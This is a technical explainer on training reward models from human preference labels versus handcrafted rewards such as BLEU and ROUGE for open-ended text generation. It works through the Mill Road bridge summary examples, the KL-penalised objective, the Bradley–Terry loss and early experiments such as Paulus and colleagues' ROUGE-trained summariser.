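# Reward models trained on small sets of human feedback in place of handcrafted rewards for open-ended text generation

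## Rewards for text generation and the case for learning them

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by sampling one token after another. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. This makes it fluent, but it can still write misleading summaries or useless advice, since the training text contains plenty of both. A second stage of training can correct this through reinforcement learning. The model writes something, a scoring function gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

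The scoring function can be handcrafted or learned. A handcrafted reward uses a formula or rules that a person wrote, such as a count of the words an output shares with a reference text (an example answer). A reward model is a neural network, separate from the language model, that developers train on people's judgements of sample texts. It can then score any response to any prompt. Using these scores to train a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first version of ChatGPT.

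### How a score trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, which here is the language model. For example, a prompt might ask for a one-sentence summary of a news item. In the item, the council has voted to close Mill Road bridge to cars for eleven weeks while engineers replace its deck, cyclists and pedestrians can still cross, and shopkeepers expect to lose trade. One training step on this prompt goes as follows.

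1. The policy samples several responses, say four.
2. The reward function scores each one: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average, 0.55, which leaves +0.35, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.35.
4. It changes the policy's parameters so that the two responses above the average become more probable and the two below it less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average.

The cycle repeats with new prompts many thousands of times. For a prompt x, a response y and a policy π with parameters θ, each response pushes θ in the direction (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where r is the reward and b is the average reward. This is REINFORCE, the oldest form of the method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most RLHF work has used, also limits how far a single update can go. In both cases the policy receives one number for a whole response, with no indication of which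 words raised or lowered it, so the developer has to express whatever they mean by good writing in that number.

Ideally, the reward would come from a person. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, Fernandes and colleagues express this ideal as finding the parameters that maximise E[h(x, M(x))], where M(x) is the model's output for prompt x and h is a person's score for it. They acknowledge that a single h is a simplification, because two people can give contradictory judgments of the same output. The more immediate obstacle is collecting enough scores. A run of 1,000 updates with 256 responses each would need 256,000 human scores, and people would have to finish scoring each batch before the next update could start. Developers therefore replace h with either a formula or a reward model.

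Any stand-in will overrate some bad text, and a policy that climbs the score freely has every chance of finding it. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it began. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the move:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], with y drawn from π,

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy wrote only two summaries of the bridge story, A and B, each half the time, and training shifts it to A nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero had nothing changed, and 0.69 if the policy now wrote A every time.

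With the penalty in place, training maximises E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where the developer chooses the coefficient β. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy is the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty weight β. If the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B, and A scores one point more, then β = 1 gives A odds of about 2.7 to 1, and β = 0.1 gives it odds of about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a small lead in score into near-certainty, whether or not the lead reflects a difference readers would notice. It also reduces variety. With no penalty, the best policy always writes the single top-scoring response to each prompt, which is a poor result when B is also a good summary.

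A reward can also improve text without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With the four scores above, it returns the response that scored 0.9. Each answer takes n times the computation. Researchers like to test rewards this way because the results don't depend on a training run, which can be unstable. The method also changes the output distribution by a predictable amount, since the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64.

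### Open-ended tasks

For some tasks the reward is easy to write by hand. If a maths problem has the answer 42, a few lines of code can compare the policy's final number with 42. If the task is to write a program, unit tests can check its outputs. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey by Mialon and colleagues of language models that reason and use tools, gives the example of an agent that shops on the web and receives a reward of 1 for buying the right product and 0 for anything else.

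Many different programs can pass the same tests, so a multitude of acceptable answers does not by itself make a task open-ended. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and also lacks any procedure that decides which they are. Summaries, stories and advice all fit. Here are the two summaries of the bridge story:

- A: "Mill Road bridge will close to cars for eleven weeks of repairs but stay open to cyclists and pedestrians."
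- B: "Shopkeepers fear losing trade when the council shuts Mill Road bridge to cars for eleven weeks."

A and B are both accurate and the right length, but a commuter would probably prefer A, while someone who follows local business would probably prefer B. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scoring open-ended text partly to the fact that a writer can convey the same intent in several ways. Mialon and colleagues add that quality depends on the context and on what the user wanted.

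Some summaries are still wrong, such as a third one, C: "Mill Road bridge will close to cyclists and pedestrians for eleven weeks of repairs but stay open to cars." C is false but contains exactly the same words as A, while A contains only half of B's words. A useful reward for this prompt must still put A and B above C. This is a problem for BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known handcrafted scores for text, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference.

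A person who has read the news item can reject C in seconds, so a reward could be learned from such judgments. Mialon and colleagues point out that judging a summary may be easier than writing one, which makes preferences faster and cheaper to collect than full demonstrations. To give a preference, a person usually compares two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best. Fernandes and colleagues note that such rankings also tend to be easier to collect than numerical scores.

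### The received view and its citations

In their survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe general-purpose text generation as "an open-ended task without deterministic answers" and say that reward models are often preferred there for their "higher sensitivity and better performance". They write that developers train these models on a "small set of human feedback that is cost-effective to gather" and then use them to reward the policy.

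They argue a paragraph earlier that it is hard to build a metric for text that is both efficient and sensitive, gives every output an absolute score, and ranks all possible outputs in a single order. Sensitivity presumably means how much the score changes when quality changes. A word count that gives A and C the same score is not sensitive to the difference in quality between them.

Wang and colleagues associate the small set of feedback with what they call offline reinforcement learning, but they use the term loosely. "Offline" usually means that the policy learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new text during training. Wang and colleagues also apply the term to InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI trained with PPO, which has the policy generate new responses throughout training. In such a system, only the fitting of the reward model can be offline, meaning that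 developers collect the labels first, fit the model once and leave it fixed while the policy trains.

Wang and colleagues cite three works for "higher sensitivity and better performance", but only one compares a learned reward with a handcrafted one. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to play the video game Minecraft. Its reward model scores how well the last sixteen frames of play match a written goal such as "hunt a cow". It was trained on 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts, with no human preference labels. On eight tasks, the researchers compared it with handwritten rewards that could read the game's internal state. The main version of the learned reward did much better at hunting cows (84% success against 48%) and much worse at shearing sheep (12% against 52%). Counting a second version as well, the learned reward did better on three of the eight tasks.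 Fan and colleagues report no statistically significant difference overall (p = 0.40) and reasonably call their method competitive, but the agents trained with the learned reward also received a hand-coded bonus for completing the task.

The second supporting work is less directly relevant, because it used no reward model and its output was actions rather than text. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to choose actions in a simulated household and a grid world. The policy learned by imitating a planner's demonstrations or, in a second set-up, from its own failed attempts, relabelled with goals they happened to achieve.

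The third is the survey by Mialon and colleagues, which reports no experiments of its own. It gives the same opinion in slightly different words, saying that BLEU and ROUGE miss much of what people want from a text and that complex human preferences are hard to capture with hard-coded functions. Mialon and colleagues list studies that used RLHF for summaries and assistants, but treat them as outside the survey's scope.

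Wang and colleagues cite two more works in support of the small, cheap set of feedback. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) proposes a competition in which agents build block structures from written instructions. The baseline builder has a handcrafted reward, which gives 1 point for a block in the right place, 0.25 for a block one step away, 0.05 for two steps, and a penalty beyond three. Human judges evaluate the contestants' agents at the end. The competition also has a writing task, in which agents ask a clarifying question when an instruction is ambiguous. Kiseleva and colleagues plan to score the questions with word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and with measures of similarity in meaning.

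In the remaining paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic do train a text assistant on a learned reward. Their innovation was to have a language model compare responses for harmlessness, with no human labels. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human labels. The experiment is good evidence about replacing human feedback, but little evidence about how small a set of human feedback is enough. Wang and colleagues may have meant to cite a different 2022 paper from the same group, on training an assistant with human feedback, which is listed next to this one in their references.

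So none of the five works compares a learned reward with a handcrafted one for text generation. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments that trained text-generating models on human preferences. Wang and colleagues later cite some of these, including OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summarisation and 2022 experiments on InstructGPT.

### The argument in five premises

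Spelled out, the received view is an argument with five premises, each of which can fail while the others hold:

1. In open-ended text, handcrafted functions miss much of what readers mean by quality.
2. A reward model that has learned from human judgements is more sensitive to that quality.
3. A small number of human labels is enough to fit such a model.
4. Fitting it offline is enough: the labels can all come from before policy training, and the model can then stay fixed.
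5. Optimising a policy against the model produces text that people prefer.

The following sections test these claims in turn, against experiments from 2018 to 2026. The first two concern measurement, and researchers can check them on a fixed set of texts without training anything. The third and fourth concern cost. The fifth needs a trained policy and human readers. It does not follow from the second, because training pushes the policy toward high scores, and the policy soon writes text unlike the samples used to check the reward. The fifth claim also doesn't specify a baseline for the readers' preference. If they prefer the new text to the starting policy's, the reward model is useful. Showing that it is better than a handcrafted reward requires training a second policy on the handcrafted reward, from the same start and with comparable effort, and having readers compare the two policies'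 texts.

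## Handcrafted reward functions for text

Researchers first wrote many handcrafted rewards for text as evaluation metrics, to compare translation or summarisation systems quickly, and later used them to train policies. These metrics measure overlap with a reference text. Developers have also written pass/fail rules about format and heuristics that need no reference, such as a bonus for new words.

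### Overlap with a reference text

Papineni (2002) and three colleagues introduced BLEU to score machine translations against translations by professionals. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so an output of "to to to to" gets two matches out of four if the reference has "to" twice. The score is

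BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)),

or the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP. Without the penalty, a policy could get a perfect score by writing very little. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c > r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. For example, every n-gram in "Mill Road bridge will close" occurs in summary A of the bridge story, but A has nineteen words and this output has five, so its score is exp(1 − 19/5), or about 0.06.

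Summarisation researchers mostly use ROUGE. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Precision P is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. The usual score is F = 2PR/(P + R). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

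To show how these scores treat meaning, we can use A as the reference: "Mill Road bridge will close to cars for eleven weeks of repairs but stay open to cyclists and pedestrians." Summary C swaps the two groups, so it wrongly says the bridge will close to cyclists and pedestrians but stay open to cars. A new summary, D, is a correct paraphrase: "Drivers must avoid Mill Road bridge during eleven weeks of repairs, though people can still walk or cycle across." All three have nineteen words, so the brevity penalty has no effect.

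| Summary | Single words matched | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (false) | 19/19 | 17/18 | 13/17 | 10/16 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| D (true) | 7/19 | 5/18 | 3/17 | 1/16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-L also scores C higher than D, 0.79 to 0.37. More references could raise D's score, since one of them might contain "walk or cycle", but they would not lower C's, because C would still match A. BLEU is also erratic on single texts. If D said "eleven weeks of work" instead of "eleven weeks of repairs", it would have no four-word match, so p₄ and the whole score would be zero.

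### Heuristics and format rules

Overlap with a reference is an even worse fit for conversation, where a good reply can go in almost any direction. Chatbots in 2016 often answered "I don't know" to anything and got stuck in loops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe et al., 2016) introduced a chatbot reward that needs no reference. It has three terms, each for something the researchers thought a good conversation should have.

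The first term is for ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used an existing dialogue model to estimate how likely each one was to follow the chatbot's turn a:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a),

where s runs over the eight replies and Nₛ is the number of tokens in each. The less likely a turn is to draw a dull reply, the higher it scores.

The second term, r₂ = −log cos(h, h′), rewards new information. Here h and h′ are vectors that the dialogue model computes for two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The speaker gets 0.11 if the turns are close in meaning, with a cosine of 0.9, and 0.69 if the cosine is 0.5.

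The third term, r₃, rewards coherence. It adds the log probability of the reply given the previous two turns to the log probability of the previous turn given the reply, each divided by length. The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

Li and colleagues trained the policy by letting two copies of it talk to each other for up to five turns. Human judges then compared it with a chatbot trained on a coherence reward alone. They rated the new policy better on single replies in 40% of cases and worse in 36%, and better on whole conversations in 72% and worse in 12%. The handcrafted reward was a success by this measure but not by BLEU, on which the new policy scored slightly lower than the other chatbot (1.28 against 1.44).

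Some conversations still looped. In one, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The second term did not penalize this loop because it compares a speaker's turn only with that speaker's previous turn, and those were different. Comparing it with earlier turns as well would catch the loop, but Li and colleagues saw a more basic problem, which was that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". They would have preferred rewards from people.

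Heuristic rewards for summaries have had less success with readers, even when training produced the property they rewarded. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) describes a reward for using words that are not in the article, to discourage copying. It made summaries much less like the article, and the paper reports ROUGE scores close to or above the best of the time. However, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, place both its ROUGE scores and its human ratings below those of the best systems. They also discuss a reward by Arumae and Liu for summaries that help a reader fill in words deleted from the reference. People who read the resulting summaries could fill in the words with high accuracy, but did not rate the summaries above those of the best system trained without reinforcement learning.

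A format rule is simpler still. It might give 1 to a summary that is one sentence of at most twenty words, and 0 to any other. Unlike unit tests for a program, this rule doesn't check what matters. It can't distinguish a true summary from a false one, and A, B, C and D all pass it. It also provides no training signal once the policy complies. If all four sampled responses score 1, subtracting the average leaves zero for each, and the prompt has no effect on the policy. Format rules are therefore most useful alongside a reward that measures content.

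### The case for a formula

Papineni and colleagues called BLEU "cheap, fast, and good", and the first two are hard to dispute. The reference texts it needs often exist already. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a standard summarisation dataset, has about 287,000 training articles with summaries, and a public dataset for English–French translation has 36 million sentence pairs. A developer can train on these without hiring annotators. BLEU also takes almost no time to compute. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained modern language models with BLEU as the reward, got good results, and found it up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

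A formula is also easy to inspect. Anyone can trace C's 0.82 to the counts in the table and see that the reward doesn't depend on who may cross the bridge. Nobody can explain a neural network's score from its parameters in this way. Two laboratories that split text into words in the same way will also get the same score for the same output, even years apart. If a policy finds a loophole, the developer can often write a rule to close it, though the next loophole may need another rule.

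Overlap works best when the acceptable answers are similar to each other. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a policy to correct sentences by learners of English, with a relative of BLEU as the reward. The metric's scores for several correction systems correlated highly with human judgements. A corrected sentence should share most of its words with the original, and the test set had four references for each sentence, so a good correction was unlikely to score badly just for its wording. The wording of good summaries and stories can vary much more. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) found that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems, but not to evaluate individual texts or anything other than translation.

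### What early training on overlap produced

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) ran one of the clearest early tests of ROUGE as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a summariser to predict the next word of the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail. Starting from this model, they trained one policy on ROUGE-L alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and next-word prediction. The reinforcement learning worked much as in the bridge example, except that they compared each sampled summary's ROUGE-L score with that of the summary the policy would write by always choosing the most probable next word.

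People then rated summaries of 100 test articles, with five raters for each summary. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it covered the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

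Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the lowest human ratings. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, began with two good sentences but continued with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, while the other two policies' summaries of the same article scored 41.58 and 44.00. The fragments probably raised the score, because a stray name or "in" can match the reference, and ROUGE has no term for grammar. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

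The mixed policy did better than ordinary training on all three measures, so ROUGE had some value as a reward, but it needed next-word prediction to keep the text fluent. The KL penalty serves the same purpose in later systems. The gains in human ratings were small, though (about 0.3 points each), and the experiment didn't include a learned reward for comparison.

Google had a similar disappointment with translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training English-to-French models on a reward called GLEU, which is different from the grammar researchers' reward of the same name. Google's engineers chose it because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences. GLEU pools all the n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. It avoids BLEU's sudden zeros, but it would still give C 0.84 and D 0.23. The training objective also included next-word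 prediction, as in the mixed policy of Paulus and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of eight models working together from 40.35 to 41.16. On a scale from 0 to 6, bilingual raters gave the translations 4.46 before and 4.44 after. Google's engineers suggested three possible reasons: the raters saw only 500 examples, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The experiment can't distinguish between these. Unlike the ROUGE experiment, it showed no harm to quality, but because of the result, Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data.

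### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

BLEU and ROUGE became popular because they could rank systems. Researchers test a metric at the system level by averaging its scores for each system over a set of documents and checking whether the averages agree with average human ratings. In a summary-level test, as described in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021), they check whether the metric can compare different systems' summaries of the same document. Reinforcement learning depends on this ability because the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt.

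A metric can be good at evaluating whole systems but poor at evaluating single outputs. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites other studies with the same pattern.

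Averaging partly explains this. Suppose system X's summaries should score 0.02 higher than system Y's on the metric, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a single document, X's summary will score higher only about 56% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 documents, the difference has a standard error of only about 0.0045, so X will almost always score higher.

Many of the errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over the many thousands of responses a policy learns from, as random errors largely would in training too. ROUGE scores C above D every time, and a policy trained on it will learn to produce texts like C. Ordinary system comparisons are less affected, as long as the systems weren't built to exploit the metric. If they were, even average scores can mislead. In the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, the policy trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest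 ROUGE-1 score of the three policies, but human raters ranked it last.

The metric may also be accurate in the wrong range of quality. Böhm and colleagues argue that an evaluation metric has to rank texts across all levels of quality, while a reward mainly has to separate the best from the mediocre and the bad. A metric that penalises gibberish but can't tell average text from good text could still rank a mixed group of systems correctly, but it would provide little useful signal for training a policy that already writes fluently. Even system rankings become unreliable when the systems' scores are close. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was near zero for pairs of systems with the small ROUGE differences that are common in practice.

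### Is a sentiment classifier handcrafted?

Some rewards are hard to classify as handcrafted or learned. For example, a developer who wants a cheerful chatbot could use a sentiment classifier, a neural network trained on texts that people have labelled as positive or negative, and take its probability of "positive" as the reward. This reward is learned in the sense that nobody wrote the rule that turns words into a number. But the labels record only whether a text is positive. The developer decided that positive text is good text, just as Li and colleagues chose the weights in the dialogue reward.

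Researchers distinguish handcrafted rewards from learned ones in different ways. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) group the outputs of machine-learning algorithms with test metrics and countable features, and separate these from models trained to reproduce feedback on qualities that are hard to quantify. Böhm and colleagues separate heuristics from rewards "learned with extra data", such as a classifier that checks whether one sentence follows logically from another. Li and colleagues call their own reward manually defined, although every term in it uses a trained network.

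One way to tell whether a reward is handcrafted is to ask whether more labels of the same kind could correct its mistakes. The summary "Mill Road bridge is getting a beautiful new deck!" is more positive than A but much less useful to a driver. More sentiment labels would only make the classifier more confident that the summary is positive, whereas more human comparisons of summaries could teach a reward model to prefer A. By this test, the sentiment reward is a handcrafted objective with a learned part. The learned part can still be valuable. A classifier for logical consequence could catch C, which contradicts A but gets full marks from ROUGE-1. It would not penalize a true summary that left out the closure.

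## How a reward model is fitted to preference labels

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used reward models to train GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise articles. Most later work follows their procedure:

1. The starting language model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators judge the responses, for example by picking the best of four.
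3. The developer copies a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score.
4. Training adjusts the copy until its scores predict the annotators' choices.
5. The developer shifts the scores to a standard average and sometimes rescales them.
6. The copy's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains on its scores, unless the developer collects new labels during training and refits it.

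The responses in step 1 can come from several sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. These summaries came from the starting policy, the current policy, other models and the people who wrote the posts.

In step 3, the new layer computes a weighted sum of the entries in the network's vector for a token. It can do this at any token, but only the number at the end-of-text token counts as the score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the Reddit experiment, found that the numbers at earlier tokens were almost always negative and, because the loss applies only at the end, had no valid meaning. A summary without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed −1, so even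 this learned reward included a handcrafted rule.

### Ratings, comparisons and critiques

Labels differ in how much work they take and how much information they can carry. The table measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Label | Most it can carry | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits | Annotators use the scale differently |
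| Better of two | 1 bit | Little information for the reading involved |
| Best of four | 2 bits | No order among the other three |
| Ranking of nine | 18.5 bits | Comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily |
| Written critique | No fixed limit | Slow to write and hard to turn into a score |

Ziegler and colleagues first asked annotators to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good annotators would often give different numbers to texts they ranked in the same order, so the researchers had to normalise each person's scores. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as annotators got used to the policy's changing output. The researchers switched to asking annotators to pick the best of four responses, after tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical ratings.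 Showing four responses rather than two also makes better use of the time an annotator spends reading the prompt.

Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from ratings of about 2,500 summaries, but they too describe preferences as cheaper to collect. Critiques are the most expensive to collect, and few datasets include them. They are also the only labels here that record why one response is better.

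### From labels to a loss

With ratings, the obvious loss is the squared error, (r(x, y) − s)², where s is the annotator's rating. If the model predicts 6.5 for summary A of the bridge story and the annotator gives it 8, the loss is 2.25. This loss doesn't account for differences in how strictly annotators rate. If a strict annotator gives A a 6 and a generous one gives it an 8, the prediction that minimizes the total loss is 7, even if both consider A the best summary they have read that day.

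Comparisons need a formula that turns two scores into the probability of a choice. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(C)) = σ(r(A) − r(C)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the annotator made.

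Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and C, the false summary with the same words, at 0.4, and an annotator prefers A. The gap of 0.8 gives this choice a probability of 0.69, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The update pushes A's score up and C's score down with a gradient weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the annotator had preferred C, the loss would have been 1.17, and the update would have pushed C's score up and A's score down with a weight of 0.69. Unexpected labels, some of which are annotators' mistakes, therefore change the model more than expected ones.

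The update can move the scores only through the model's parameters θ, which change in the direction

0.31 × (∇r(x, A) − ∇r(x, C)).

For the new output layer, this is 0.31 times the difference between the vectors the network computed for A and C. A network that only counted words would compute the same vector for both, so the difference would be zero and the label would not change the network's weights. To learn from this comparison, the network has to represent word order well enough to distinguish a bridge closed to cars from one closed to cyclists.

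For a choice among k responses, the probability that the annotator picks response b is e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all k, and the loss is again minus its logarithm. With k = 2, this is the pairwise loss. Suppose the annotator sees A, C and two other true summaries, B and D, which both score 0.8, and picks A. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.36, so the loss is 1.03. The update raises A's score with a strength of 0.64 and lowers the scores of B and D with a strength of 0.24 each and that of C with 0.16. C's score is lowered least, although C is the only false summary, because it was already the lowest and the label doesn't indicate which summary is worst.

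For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the developers shuffled all the pairs together. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same text up to eight times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the fit, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

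Developers can also combine ratings with the pairwise loss. *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses the loss −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m), where the margin m grows with the difference between the two ratings. The margin keeps some of the information in the ratings about how much better one response is. With a margin of 0.5, the gap of 0.8 between A and C counts as 0.3, so the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.55 and training continues to push the scores apart.

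### Only differences within a prompt count

If the model added 10 to every score for the bridge story, A would score 11.2 and C 10.4. The gap would still be 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the update would not change. The model could add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the fit, so a summary that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a summary of another article that scores −2.

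Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does no harm when training compares responses to that prompt. Subtracting the average score, as in the REINFORCE example, removes the constant, and best-of-n sampling is unaffected. The constant can matter when an algorithm pools scores from different prompts. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning can become much noisier because the loss doesn't determine this constant.

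Normalisation only partly solves the problem. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with example answers written by annotators. Both used the same shift for every prompt, so differences in scores between prompts remained. A more thorough method subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the log odds that people would prefer the new response to the reference, which has the same meaning for every prompt.

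Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted preferences. Doubling scores of 1.2 and 0.4 raises the predicted preference for A from 0.69 to 0.83. Doubling the scores also has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, which kept the ranking of the responses and made a given β comparable from one fit to the next. After rescaling, however, the gaps between scores no longer gave the log odds directly.

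### Fitting with few labels

Developers start from a pretrained language model because a few thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network English, though they can teach it which of the distinctions it already makes are important. In the simplest case, the only new parameters are the weights of the output layer.

The choice of starting model has a large effect. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports widely varying results from fitting many models to the same small dataset. One factor is size. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the models predicted 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of held-out choices, respectively. The model's earlier training also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that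 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family that is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than Llama-based models ten times its size.

The reward model with the best benchmark score can be a poor choice for training a given policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and found that benchmark scores predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87). They then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models that started from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they had top benchmark scores. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model.

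Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass over the labels so that the model wouldn't memorise them, and this became standard practice. Later results suggest that this is cautious but not always necessary. Of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues compared across starting models and datasets, eight had made two passes. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, usually stopped training after one or two passes, when accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, but found no significant fall in accuracy even after five. If the developer can spare the labels, accuracy on held-out comparisons is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of passes.

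Developers also choose how much of the network to train. Training only the output layer carries the least risk of memorising labels, but it can only reweight features the network already computes. Training the whole network can create new features, but it increases the risk of memorisation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, training only B and A. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts about 16,000 numbers instead of about a million.

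Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used LoRA to fit ten models to comparisons of chatbot replies. Using the text alone, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding four handcrafted features (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the reply was a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. A few well-chosen handcrafted features may therefore still improve a learned reward when data is limited.

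Ziegler and colleagues tried to share one network between the reward model and the policy, but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and two million training episodes for the policy. The reward model would have needed many passes over its labels to keep up with the policy's training, and it overfitted.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, and that the randomness in their choices depends only on the gap between two responses on that scale. This means that odds multiply across comparisons. If response A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.8 above C, annotators prefer A to B with odds of 2.2 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. They therefore prefer A to C with odds of about 5 to 1, or 83% of the time, whatever the texts are about.

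Data from Huang and colleagues fit the second assumption fairly well. Annotators marked each comparison on a scale from 1 to 9 with no 5. The largest reward model agreed with 79.5% of choices marked 1 and 76.5% of those marked 9, but only 58.9% and 58.1% of those marked 4 and 6. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean low confidence and find the high accuracy there surprising. The symmetry makes more sense if the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. The model would then have done best where the gap in quality was widest. Its accuracy also rose with the gap between the scores it gave the two summaries, though it didn't match the Bradley–Terry curve exactly.

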